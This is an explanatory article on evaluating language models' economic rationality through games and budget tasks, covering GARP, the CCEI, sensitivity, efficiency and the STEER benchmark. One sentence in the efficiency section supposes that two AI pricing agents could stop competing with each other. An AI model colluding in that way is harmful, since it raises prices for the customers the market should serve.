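# Economic games as tests of rationality in language models: consistency, sensitivity and efficiency

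## Why language models are tested with economic games

An economic game is a situation with stated players, moves and payoffs, where each player's result may depend on what the others do. Common examples are auctions, price negotiations and dividing a sum of money. Economists use these games to work out what a sensible decision-maker would do, and run them in laboratories to see how far people depart from it. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and score what the models write or do. Much of this work refers to three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. STEER uses written questions about rational choice, EconArena uses auctions and number-guessing games, and GLEE uses bargaining, selling and persuasion in conversation.

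The practical reason for these tests is that people are delegating economic decisions to language models. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" in November 2026 that lets an AI agent pay for purchases within limits the customer sets, and that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. That fall, the payment company Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and many of them misinterpreted what the shopper wanted or failed to ask the right questions. People also already use language models for stock picking and financial analysis, as Raman, Lundy and colleagues note in *STEER-ME*, a successor to STEER.

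People who delegate a purchase to an agent may not be able to tell how well it did. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let models buy, sell and haggle over their belongings, with no human approving any deal. Anthropic ran the market four times and, in two of the runs, randomly assigned each person a stronger or weaker model. People with the weaker model got worse deals but did not seem to notice, even when a survey showed them the results of all four runs. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one randomized run and the stronger model in the other, 11 ranked the weaker model's results higher. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent decides, and evaluating one requires some other standard.

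Most shopping decisions have no exact standard, since whether a television suits a household is a matter of judgement. In a game, the designer specifies what each outcome pays each player, so anyone can calculate good moves and compare the model's moves with them. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tasks for AI agents, compares its own pricing task with VendingBench, a simulated vending-machine business. Both score a model by profit, but researchers can calculate the most profitable action in each period only in the pricing task. It is hard to judge a profit of $500 without knowing whether the most anyone could have made was $520 or $5,000.

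Guo, Bu and colleagues chose games on similar grounds for EconArena, which they introduced in *Economics Arena for Large Language Models* (2024). Earlier studies had mostly compared models' play with human play, but resemblance to people does not show whether either played well. But a game with clearly stated payoffs does not test whether a model can find out what a customer wants, which is what Visa's agents got wrong.

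### A small game worked by hand

Suppose a seller owns a lamp that is worth nothing to her and $10 to a buyer, who has offered $5. She can accept, or she can hold out for $8, in which case the buyer either pays or walks away for good. The seller and the buyer are the players, and these choices are their moves. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which a player might have to move, so the buyer's strategy includes whether he would pay $8, even if the seller accepts his first offer.

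A payoff is what a player receives under the rules of the game. If the lamp sells for $8, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $2, because he pays $8 for something worth $10 to him. The table lists the seller's payoff first and the buyer's second.

| | Buyer would pay $8 | Buyer would walk away at $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller takes $5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Seller holds out for $8 | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the move that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the buyer would pay, the seller's best response is to hold out, which gets her $8 instead of $5. If he would walk away, her best response is to take the $5, because holding out would get her nothing. A dominant strategy is one that is at least as good as any other whatever the others do. Being willing to pay is a dominant strategy for the buyer, because paying leaves him with $2 instead of nothing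 if the seller holds out, and he gets $5 whatever he had planned if she takes the $5. The seller has no dominant strategy, since her best response depends on what the buyer would do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. To find the equilibria, go through the cells:

- Top left (5, 5): the seller could get 8 by holding out, so this is not an equilibrium.
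- Bottom left (8, 2): the seller would drop to 5 by changing and the buyer to 0, so this is one.
- Top right (5, 5): the seller would drop to 0, and the buyer would gain nothing by changing his plan, so this is another.
- Bottom right (0, 0): either player gains by changing, so this is not one.

(If the buyer may also choose at random there are further equilibria like the top-right one, in which he would pay with a probability of at most five in eight and the seller takes the $5.)

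The top-right equilibrium is a little odd because it depends on the buyer's threat to walk away, which would cost him $2 to carry out. Economists deal with such cases by backward induction, or reasoning from the end of the game. Once the seller has asked for $8, the buyer pays because he gains $2 by paying and nothing by walking away. The seller foresees this and asks for $8. That leaves only the bottom-left cell, which is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies still form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach.

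All of this assumes that the players care only about dollars. Utility is how much a player values an outcome, and it may differ from the payoff. A buyer who would rather lose $2 than reward a hard bargainer gets more utility by walking away. People often behave like this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other, the responder, either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that the first experiments, in 1982, contradicted the prediction that responders would accept any positive offer. Test designers can state payoffs in a prompt, but they can't observe a model's utility, so a model that turns down a profitable deal may have miscalculated or may be acting on something other than dollars. Telling the model to care only about dollars reduces this ambiguity but doesn't quite remove it.

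The payoff table also leaves out what players say to each other. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two offers of the same 40–60 split in a business partnership. The first offer justifies the split by the other party's expertise, and the second by the resources the proposer has already put in. The terms are identical, but the reactions may well differ. This is why there is interest in language-based games, in which players can send each other free text along with their moves.

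### Three things called rationality

The *Game Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that economists and philosophers in the same discussion can use "rational" to mean different things. The word also has at least three meanings in tests of language models, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

One meaning of rationality is consistency, where a player's choices fit together as if they came from one stable set of preferences. A person who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea is inconsistent, because no fixed ranking of the drinks produces those choices. The idea owes much to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently promotes, with no reference to inner satisfaction. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) uses this meaning when it scores models'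 spending decisions by how close they come to maximising some utility function. Because any utility function will do, an agent that always buys the most expensive television in the shop is perfectly consistent, even if the person it is buying for wants a cheaper one.

The customer cares more about whether the agent's choices serve her goal. The encyclopedia defines an economically rational player as one that can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to them, and choose the actions that bring the outcomes it likes best, given what the others do. Guo and colleagues start from a version of this, the textbook assumption that a rational agent aims to maximise its own utility. An agent that prefers expensive televisions fails to serve the customer's goal if she has asked for a cheap one.

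In its game-theory tasks, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) has copies of one model play each other and measures rationality by how closely they keep to the equilibrium strategies. But equilibrium requires players to be right about one another as well as sensible. In the lamp example, the seller might have good grounds for thinking that the buyer would walk away, and so take the $5, when he would in fact have paid $8. She would have made the best choice given her beliefs, and he would have followed his dominant strategy, but they would end up in the top-left cell, which is not an equilibrium.

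*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that two players reach a Nash equilibrium if both are rational and each knows what the other will do. Common knowledge of rationality (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium. A model's distance from equilibrium (the gap between its move or payoff and the one an equilibrium prescribes) can therefore come from poor calculation or from expecting its opponents to play irrationally. The score alone cannot distinguish these causes, so Guo and colleagues tried to separate them by also having models play against programmed rational players and telling the models that these opponents were rational.

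Subgame perfection raises a harder problem, and game theorists still disagree about it. In some long games, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and backward induction prescribes stopping at the first move. If the second player gets a turn, the first has already done something the reasoning ruled out. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny argued that the players can then no longer have common knowledge of rationality. Defenders of the equilibrium reply that it follows if players keep assuming that everyone will choose rationally from then on, whatever has happened so far. That assumption is easier to accept after one strange move than after five. So a model that leaves the prescribed path late in a negotiation, after several odd offers from the other side, may be revising its beliefs reasonably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game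 Theory* treats it as an open question whether choosing as the theory prescribes is rational in the ordinary sense.

### Forms of test

Researchers have used five main forms of test.

- In written questions, a model reads a described decision and picks or calculates an answer that the examiner can mark right or wrong.
- In budget choices, a model divides a sum between goods at varying prices, many times over, and researchers check whether the choices fit together.
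- In games of single moves, each model names a bid, a number or an action, and the rules turn the moves into payoffs.
- In games played in conversation, two players exchange offers and arguments over several turns before they agree or part.
- In work with real or simulated businesses, a model sets prices, buys stock or trades goods over a longer stretch, and researchers look at the profit or the deals.

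The studies use different names for their scores. STEER scores answers on separate elements of rational choice and collects the results in a report card. Guo and colleagues track payoffs, distance from equilibrium, how often a model wins and how often it breaks the rules. They also track how its strategy changes across configurations (settings of a game's parameters, such as a bidder's budget). Shapira and colleagues record each player's self-gain (what that player earns) and the efficiency and fairness of the outcome.

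Much of this fits under three headings, although the benchmarks do not all use them: consistency (discussed above), sensitivity and efficiency. Sensitivity is how much behaviour changes when a feature of the task changes. The lamp seller should act differently on learning that the buyer never pays more than $5, but should act the same if the lamp becomes a kettle with the same payoffs. Efficiency is how much of the joint gain available in a game the players realise. A sale at either $5 or $8 realises the full $10, and only a walkout loses it. Self-gain and fairness concern how the players share that gain, so they need separate scores.

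### Tests that read rationality off text

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* credits the economist John Horton with asking, in 2023, what a language model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of. The answer depends on what the researcher can observe, which is usually text. A semantic-level test judges rationality only from the text a model produces about a described situation, without real stakes or a look at the computation behind it. Written questions and hypothetical budget choices are tests of this kind. Most of the games are too, because the dollars exist only as numbers in a prompt, even if an opponent reacts to what the model does.

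Most studies of models' preferences collect stated preferences, where a model names an option and its answer has no consequences. People's stated preferences differ systematically from their actual choices, and the same might be true of models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore requires twenty models to carry out the tasks they choose. It also criticises an earlier study for using the term "revealed preference" for choices that had no consequences for the models. Real stakes can also fall on someone other than the model. In Project Deal, actual belongings changed hands, but the gains and losses went to the employees, so a model that sold too cheaply lost nothing.

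*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examines the probabilities behind a model's written answers. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a model is offered options A and B, researchers can read the probability of each label directly. They can check how much of the total probability falls on the two labels, and whether a model that is indifferent between the options, and has no bias towards whichever comes first, gives each label half. A single written "A" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%, though asking many times would reveal some of this difference. Neither method shows how the model arrived at the probabilities, which are only the last stage of its computation.

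## What consistency, sensitivity and efficiency measure

### Consistency and revealed preference

Suppose a shopper spends his full budget of $12 each day on tea and coffee. On Monday tea costs $2 a packet and coffee costs $1, and he buys five packets of tea and two of coffee. On Tuesday tea costs $1 and coffee costs $2, and he buys two packets of tea and five of coffee. With tea written first, he buys the bundle (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) and the bundle (2, 5) at prices (1, 2).

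On Monday, (2, 5) would have cost only $9. He could have bought it and had $3 left for more of either drink, so if he always likes having more, he must prefer (5, 2). But on Tuesday, (5, 2) would have cost only $9 and he bought (2, 5), so no stable ranking of the bundles fits both days.

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Bundle A is "directly revealed preferred" to bundle B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, and "strictly directly revealed preferred" if B cost less. These comparisons can form a chain, such as from A to B to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is the condition that if a chain runs from A to B, then B is never strictly directly revealed preferred to A. The tea and coffee purchases violate GARP in the simplest way, since each bundle is strictly directly revealed preferred to the other.

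GARP matters because of a theorem that Afriat proved in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964). Varian restated Afriat's condition as GARP in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982). According to the theorem, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, that rates each purchase at least as highly as anything else the shopper could have afforded that day. Without the assumption that more is better, any set of purchases would be consistent, because the shopper could be indifferent between all bundles.

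The theorem also has a form that a computer can check. Give each day's bundle a utility number u, and each day a positive number λ, which is roughly the value of an extra dollar on that day. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers such that, for every pair of days s and t:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t)

In the example, the bracket is 9 − 12 = −3 in both directions. With Monday as day t, Tuesday's bundle must have lower utility than Monday's. With Tuesday as day t, the opposite must hold, so no utility numbers can satisfy both conditions.

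Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that theorems of this kind suit the evaluation of language models. An examiner can easily generate budget problems and check a model's answers against each other, without an answer key. GARP is both necessary and sufficient for choices to be consistent with maximising some utility function, so if a model passes, no further test of the same choices could show that it is not maximising one.

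### The critical cost efficiency index

Real purchases rarely satisfy GARP exactly, so researchers measure how badly they violate it. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. For a given number e between 0 and 1, A beats B only if B cost no more than e times what the shopper spent on A. Lowering e removes comparisons and the contradictions that depend on them. The CCEI is the highest e at which no contradiction remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values).

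With e at 0.8, the shopper's $12 counts as $9.60. That is more than the $9 cost of the bundle he passed over, so his choices still imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other. With e at 0.75, the $12 counts as $9, and his choices no longer imply that either bundle is strictly better, so the CCEI is 0.75.

Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that such a score means the shopper could have reached the same utility for about 25% less on at least one day, whatever well-behaved utility function we assume he has. In this example, he must like one of the bundles at least as much as the other, and he could have bought that bundle for $9 on the day he bought the other.

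There is also a utility function for which he never overspends by more than about 25%. For example, suppose the utility of a bundle is the smaller of two numbers: twice the tea plus the coffee, and the tea plus twice the coffee. Both of his bundles then have a utility of 9, and the least he could have paid for that utility on either day is $9.

### Comparing with random choice

Whether 0.75 is a bad score depends on how someone choosing at random would do. Suppose a person picks a point on each day's budget line, with all points equally likely. The two lines cross at (4, 4), so the choices contradict each other only if the person buys more than four packets of tea on Monday and more than four of coffee on Tuesday. Each of these has a probability of one third. Random choosers therefore pass GARP eight times out of nine, and only one in 36 would score 0.75 or lower. If Tuesday's prices had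 been double Monday's, nobody could have failed, because Monday's bundle would have cost too much on Tuesday.

A perfect score on an easy set of budgets is therefore not evidence of rationality. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) credits the economist Gary Becker with introducing random choosers as a comparison in 1962. In 1987 Bronars used this comparison to measure a test's power, the share of random choosers that fail the test.

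More budgets give a random chooser more chances to violate GARP, but more goods can have the opposite effect. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that for a fixed number of choices, GARP's power to rule anything out falls exponentially as the number of goods grows. With prices modelled on household shopping data, the loss of power is serious even at moderate numbers of goods. This qualifies Andrews's suggestion that GARP may be a stronger test of language models in settings richer than two goods and a few budgets, because adding goods without adding budgets may weaken the test.

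Researchers also have to decide what score counts as good enough. Varian suggested 0.95, but admitted that his reasons were sentimental. Others have used 0.90, in one case because most random choosers scored below it on the budgets used. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, replace the fixed cut-off with one calculated for each person. They take the proportions in which the person bought the goods, such as five of tea to two of coffee, and shuffle them across the budgets. If the person chose proportions without considering prices, every shuffled order was as likely as the real one. The test compares the real CCEI with the scores of the shuffled versions.

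In their example, someone makes nine choices between two goods and scores 0.984, which looks nearly perfect. Of the 362,880 possible orders of those choices, 2.49% score at least as high. This is enough to reject random choice at the usual 5% level, but not at 1%. Our tea and coffee shopper does much worse, since swapping his proportions between the days would remove the contradiction. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) reports a similar test on 39 models' answers to moral questions. Only seven models scored higher than 95% of the randomised versions of their answers.

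Cherchye and colleagues simulated the shuffling test with up to 16 goods and found that its power rose with the number of goods, unlike the power of GARP. But they drew prices that could differ tenfold, which makes contradictions easier to find, and they measured how often the test recognises people who nearly maximise a utility function.

### Objections to the CCEI

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the common reading that a shopper with a CCEI of 0.8 wasted 20% of his money. He argues that money is only wasted relative to some goal that the shopper could have reached for less money. The goal can't be the shopper's utility, because no utility function fits the choices. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2024) used the index to rate investors for other participants deciding whether to let one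 choose for them, and described it, roughly, as "money left on the table".

Perhaps the goal is just to own the same bundles. Echenique gives an example in which a shopper spends $1 on each of two days and has a CCEI of 0.8. Each bundle would have been cheaper on the other day, at $0.50 and $0.80, so buying them the other way round would have saved 35%, not 20%. The CCEI comes out at 0.8 because removing one comparison is enough to break a cycle, and it depends on the comparison that takes the least shrinking to remove. (In the tea and coffee example both figures are 25%, but only because the two days mirror each other.)

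Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and Echenique recommends that researchers adopt their wording. Although a single score has a precise meaning, ranking people by their scores can mislead. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Under one set, they spend 10% of their budget on the first good and 90% on the second, and under the other they do the reverse. Alice follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. At the prices in the example, both score 0.8, even though Alice is steadier.

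In another of his examples, the score rises from about 0.42 to 0.5 as a shopper's two sets of tastes move further apart. I find this example weaker than the case of Alice and Bob because the result depends on how he measures the gap between tastes. He uses the straight-line distance between two lists of spending shares. If he added up the differences in shares instead, the gap wouldn't change.

 Echenique himself calls the choice of measure arbitrary but reasonable.

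Scores also depend on the budgets. Echenique describes a shopper who spends 98% of her money on one good one day and 98% on another good the next. With one pair of price lists her CCEI is about 0.2, and with another pair she doesn't violate GARP at all. Random choosers would do equally well on both pairs, so even a random baseline would not reveal the difference. CCEIs from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the experiments used the same budgets.

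The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose that on Tuesday the tea and coffee shopper buys (4, 4) instead of (2, 5). The bundle (4, 4) costs $12 on both days. On Monday he chose (5, 2) when (4, 4) cost the same, so he must like (5, 2) at least as much as (4, 4). On Tuesday he chose (4, 4) when (5, 2) cost only $9, so he must strictly prefer (4, 4), which violates GARP. But if e is even slightly below 1, (4, 4) costs more than Monday's reduced budget and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e that remove the contradiction, so it equals 1.

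Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the examiner draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. Rounding prices to whole dollars can make that probability positive. So can letting the model see its earlier answers, since its choices may then depend on earlier prices.

Echenique advises reporting several measures. One alternative is the money pump index, which reflects how much money a trader could extract from someone with inconsistent preferences. A trader who could buy each of the original tea and coffee bundles at the other day's prices would pay $9 for each and sell it for $12, making $6 in total. The index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but Andrews notes that it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

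### Sensitivity that theory requires

GARP limits how choices may respond to prices but doesn't determine how strongly they should respond. Predictions can be more definite in a game with stated payoffs.

Suppose Rosa and Karl are dividing $10. Rosa proposes a split, and if Karl accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, he proposes a split a month later, and if Rosa refuses that one, both get nothing. Karl values a dollar next month at d dollars today, so a higher d means he is more patient. We assume an indifferent player accepts.

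Backward induction gives Rosa's best offer. In the second month Karl would propose to keep all $10, and Rosa would accept because refusing gets her nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $10 × d to Karl today, so Rosa has to offer him that much. If d is 0.5 she should offer $5, and if d is 0.9 she should offer $9.

To measure a model's sensitivity to patience, a researcher has it play Rosa many times with d at 0.5 and many times with d at 0.9, keeps everything else the same, and compares the average offers. In theory, the averages should differ by $4. If the model offers $5 and $6 on average, it responds in the right direction but only a quarter as strongly as it should. If the researcher had also raised the stakes, they could not tell from the offers which change the model was responding to.

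This comparison measures how a model responds to a change in patience, which its distance from equilibrium doesn't show. A model that always offers $7 is $2 away from the equilibrium offer in both conditions. A model that offers $3 and then $7 is also $2 away both times, but its offer rises by exactly as much as the equilibrium offer does.

### Sensitivity that theory forbids

Other changes should have no effect, such as renaming the moves "accept" and "refuse" as "J" and "F" while keeping their payoffs. Even a change in Rosa's own patience makes no difference in this game, because she would get nothing in the second month anyway. Her patience would matter if the players could make offers back and forth with no last round, a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982. Researchers therefore have to work out the right responses for each game.

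Researchers estimate an unwanted response in the same way as a wanted one, except that the predicted difference is zero. Averages can hide unwanted responses. If renaming the moves makes a model switch from accepting to refusing in some games and the reverse in equally many others, its acceptance rate stays the same. Comparing the answers game by game reveals the switches.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They gave it sets of 25 budget choices and computed a CCEI for each set. The scores dropped significantly when they changed how they stated the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", without changing the budgets. The scores also dropped when the model had to pick from 11 listed bundles instead of anywhere on the budget line, but that result is harder to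 interpret because listing the bundles removes options as well as changing the format. Chen and colleagues note that with a discrete menu, even a chooser with a well-behaved utility function can violate GARP.

Comparing scores across wordings can also miss the effect of wording, because a model might follow one set of preferences under one wording and a different set under the other, and score 1 both times. As a stricter check, Andrews proposes describing the same problems in several ways and testing all the answers together, so that contradictions between paraphrases count as violations. He would keep the model's assigned role fixed within each batch, since there is no obvious reason for its choices as a pensioner to match its choices as a student.

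It can be rational to respond to an option's name. If two friends have to pick the same café without talking, and one café is called The Meeting Place, both have a good reason to go there. The name changes what each can expect the other to do, even though the payoffs stay the same. Names can also affect utility, as when a designer renames a move "betray" and the player would rather not betray anyone. The clearest tests of renaming therefore use neutral labels and games in which one move is best whatever the other players do.

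### Efficiency

The joint gain from an outcome is the sum of the players' gains, and efficiency is the share of the largest possible joint gain that they achieve. Suppose ten pairs bargain over the earlier lamp, which is worth $10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If eight pairs trade, efficiency is 80%, whatever prices they agree on.

Efficiency differs from the share of negotiations that end in a deal. If the lamp were worth $12 to the seller, selling it to this buyer would destroy $2 of value, so the efficient outcome would be no sale, and an agent that always closes a deal would get this case wrong.

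Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other possible outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Suppose two business partners can choose a plan that pays them $6 each or one that pays one partner $10 and the other $1. Both plans are Pareto efficient because switching from either to the other hurts someone, even though the equal plan has a joint gain of $12 and the unequal plan only $11. If the partners can pay each other, only the equal plan remains Pareto efficient. They could choose it and have the partner who would get $1 under the unequal plan pay the other $4.50. They would then have $1.50 and $10.50, so both would do better than under the unequal plan.

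Efficiency describes the outcome, not the reasoning that led to it. A seller who immediately gives away a lamp she has no use for produces a perfectly efficient outcome and gains nothing, while a rational seller can produce an inefficient one. Suppose the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows only that the lamp is worth either $10 or $4 to the buyer, with equal probability. If she asks for $4, she gets $4 for certain. If she asks for $10, she sells half the time and gets $5 on average, so she asks for $10. The players then realise an average of $5 of the $7 joint gain available, or about 71%.

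Efficiency also depends on whose gains are counted. Suppose two shops earn $6 each if both keep their prices high and $3 each if both cut them, while a shop that cuts alone earns $8 and leaves the other with $1. Cutting is a dominant strategy, so rational shops both cut and earn a total of $6 out of a possible $12. That is 50% efficiency if only the shops' earnings count, but their customers pay less. A higher efficiency score for two pricing agents may therefore mean that they have stopped competing.

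### Why no single measure is enough

A simple rule can achieve perfect consistency. Suppose an agent always spends half its budget on tea and half on coffee. At the prices in the first example, it buys (3, 6) on Monday and (6, 3) on Tuesday. These choices don't contradict each other, because each bundle would have cost $15 on the other day, more than the $12 budget. The agent satisfies GARP at any prices, because splitting the money equally maximises the number of packets of tea multiplied by the number of packets of coffee. It remains consistent even if the customer only drinks coffee, although it then wastes half the money every day.

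A consistent agent can also overspend by an amount a customer would notice. Polisson and Quah describe someone who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. These choices satisfy GARP, but they cost $10 in total, while buying the larger amount at the lower prices would have cost $8. Polisson and Quah defend such choices because a household may have good reason to buy more food during a festival, even at higher prices, but they would clearly be a mistake for an agent stocking a cupboard.

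Comparing an agent's choices with random ones doesn't solve the problem, and it can count against a consistent agent. Someone who always buys two units of cereal for every unit of milk satisfies GARP. But the test that Cherchye and colleagues devised shuffles the proportions in which a person buys goods, and shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so the test cannot distinguish this person from a random chooser. They exclude this case by assuming that people always value more of each good.

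In the bargaining game, a rule can do well on one of the other measures and poorly on another. The table compares four rules Rosa might follow, with results averaged over d = 0.5 and d = 0.9. Karl accepts any offer worth at least as much to him as waiting. If he refuses, he gets $10 a month later, which is worth $5 or $9 today.

| Rosa's rule | Offers at d = 0.5 and 0.9 | Change in offer | Efficiency | Rosa's gain |
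|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the equilibrium amount | $5, $9 | $4 | 100% | $3.00 |
| Give everything away | $10, $10 | $0 | 100% | $0 |
| Always offer $7 | $7, $7 | $0 | 95% | $1.50 |
| Offer $2 less than equilibrium | $3, $7 | $4 | 70% | $0 |

If Rosa gives everything away, the outcome is as efficient as equilibrium play. If she always offers $2 too little, her offers vary with patience exactly as they should, but Karl refuses every time and she gets nothing. Renaming the moves would not change the offers under any of these rules, so a test of unwanted sensitivity would not distinguish them either.

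Only Rosa's own gain distinguishes the equilibrium rule from the others, and only because Karl bargains rationally. If he accepted every offer, Rosa would keep $7 and $3, an average of $5, by offering $2 less than the equilibrium rule each time. The equilibrium rule would still earn her an average of $3.

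## Written questions about rational choice: STEER and STEER-ME

A GARP test only compares a model's choices with each other, so it can't show whether they were good for anyone. A written question can show this if the examiner knows the right answer. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 24,500 multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, each with one correct option.

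### How STEER is built

Raman and colleagues first surveyed the economics literature and divided rational decision-making into 64 "elements", each a single ability for which some notion of a right answer exists. The elements belong to four groups:

- Foundations are skills such as arithmetic, probability, logic and working out what other people believe.
- Decisions by a single agent include ranking options consistently, maximising expected utility and avoiding common biases.
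- Decisions involving other agents include finding dominant strategies, best responses and Nash equilibria.
- Decisions on behalf of others include combining several people's preferences into one choice.

Where theory doesn't recommend a single action, the question asks for a specified behaviour, such as a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The researchers produced questions for 49 of the 64 elements. They wrote templates by hand, each with instructions and a sample question, and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, generate more questions of the same kind. One sample question is about an unfinished factory that has lost much of its expected value. The model used it to generate a question about a software project overtaken by a competitor, with blanks for the amounts of money.

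Suppose we fill in the blanks so that a company has spent $8 million on software that it expected to bring in $12 million. It now expects only $3 million, and finishing the software would cost another $4 million. The company should abandon the project, because finishing it would lose a further $1 million. Anyone who continues because of the $8 million already spent commits the sunk cost fallacy, the bias this element tests for.

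The templates vary by domain (such as job offers, medicine or auctions) and by grade level, from 1 to 13, with harder questions at higher grades. For example, arithmetic questions have higher grades when their numbers have more digits, and questions about Nash equilibrium range from grade 8 to grade 11. Raman and colleagues admit that the grades are somewhat arbitrary. After a program removed badly formatted questions, two people checked a random sample of about a tenth of the rest and judged 98.54% of the sample valid.

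The results go into a report card. The user picks the grades, domains and scoring method, and decides what deserves a good mark. Someone who wants a sound adviser would give a model good marks for avoiding human biases, while a researcher who wants a stand-in for human subjects might give it good marks for reproducing them.

### One question and five scores

In one grade 3 question, the model must choose the job with the higher expected salary. Job P pays $82,500 a year with no bonus, while Job Q pays $75,000 a year with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. Job Q is correct because its expected salary is $75,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $85,000.

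Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It's hard to compare across elements, because guessing gets half the questions right when there are two options but only a quarter when there are four. Normalized accuracy is meant to correct for this by measuring how much better a model does than guessing.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The examiner sorts the answers into ten bins by the probability the model gave its chosen option, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 95% on 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, then gives 65% on another 40 and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A model can have no calibration error and still do no better than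 guessing, for example if it gives each of two options 50% and is right half the time.

Domain robustness is a model's exact-match accuracy in its worst domain. If a model gets 90% of expected-utility questions about jobs right but only 55% of those about medicine, it scores 55%. This is a sensible measure for someone who doesn't know which domain they will use the model in, but it tends to fall as the number of domains grows, because the lowest of many noisy scores partly reflects bad luck.

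Dependency robustness measures how much better a model does on an advanced element than on the simpler ones it depends on. For example, finding a best response requires telling which payoff is larger. The examiner adds up the score differences for every prerequisite on which the model does worse than on the advanced element. If a model scores 0.5 on the advanced element and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on its prerequisites, the total is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Despite the name, a higher total is worse, because it suggests that the model may have learned to handle the advanced questions in their usual form and could fail if someone phrased them in terms of the simpler steps.

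### Which formula for normalized accuracy?

According to the published conference paper, normalized accuracy is exact-match accuracy minus chance accuracy, divided by chance accuracy, and it lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct for two options but not for more. With four options, a perfect model would score (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3. Dividing by 1 minus chance accuracy instead would give a perfect model a score of 1 for any number of options.

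| Options | Correct answers | Divided by chance | Divided by 1 − chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | −1 | −0.33 |

STEER probably uses the second formula. It describes GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers, which is only correct in general if the denominator is 1 minus chance. In STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues instead give a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtract 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. The average of these points equals the second formula.

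The results table in the STEER paper doesn't settle the question. GPT-4 Turbo leads Llama-2 70b, an open model from Meta, by 22 percentage points in exact-match accuracy but by only 0.04 in normalized accuracy. Under either formula, the gaps could differ this much only if Llama-2 70b beat GPT-4 Turbo by wide margins on some elements. Yet Raman and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo won nearly all its head-to-head comparisons. The two accuracy columns may come from different sets of answers, or one of them may contain an error. Exact-match accuracy is the safer figure for comparing models, and small differences in normalized accuracy don't mean much.

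### Results from the models of 2023

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, from small open ones with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4 Turbo. When the models gave answers without explanations, GPT-4 Turbo got 63.6% of the questions right, GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.7% and Llama-2 70b 41.7%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing.

The smallest version of Llama-2 got only 9% right, far worse than guessing, but probably not because it preferred bad decisions. Raman and colleagues explain in STEER-ME that a model sometimes gives its highest probability to something other than an option letter, which can pull its score below chance. In that later benchmark, they count only the probabilities on valid options.

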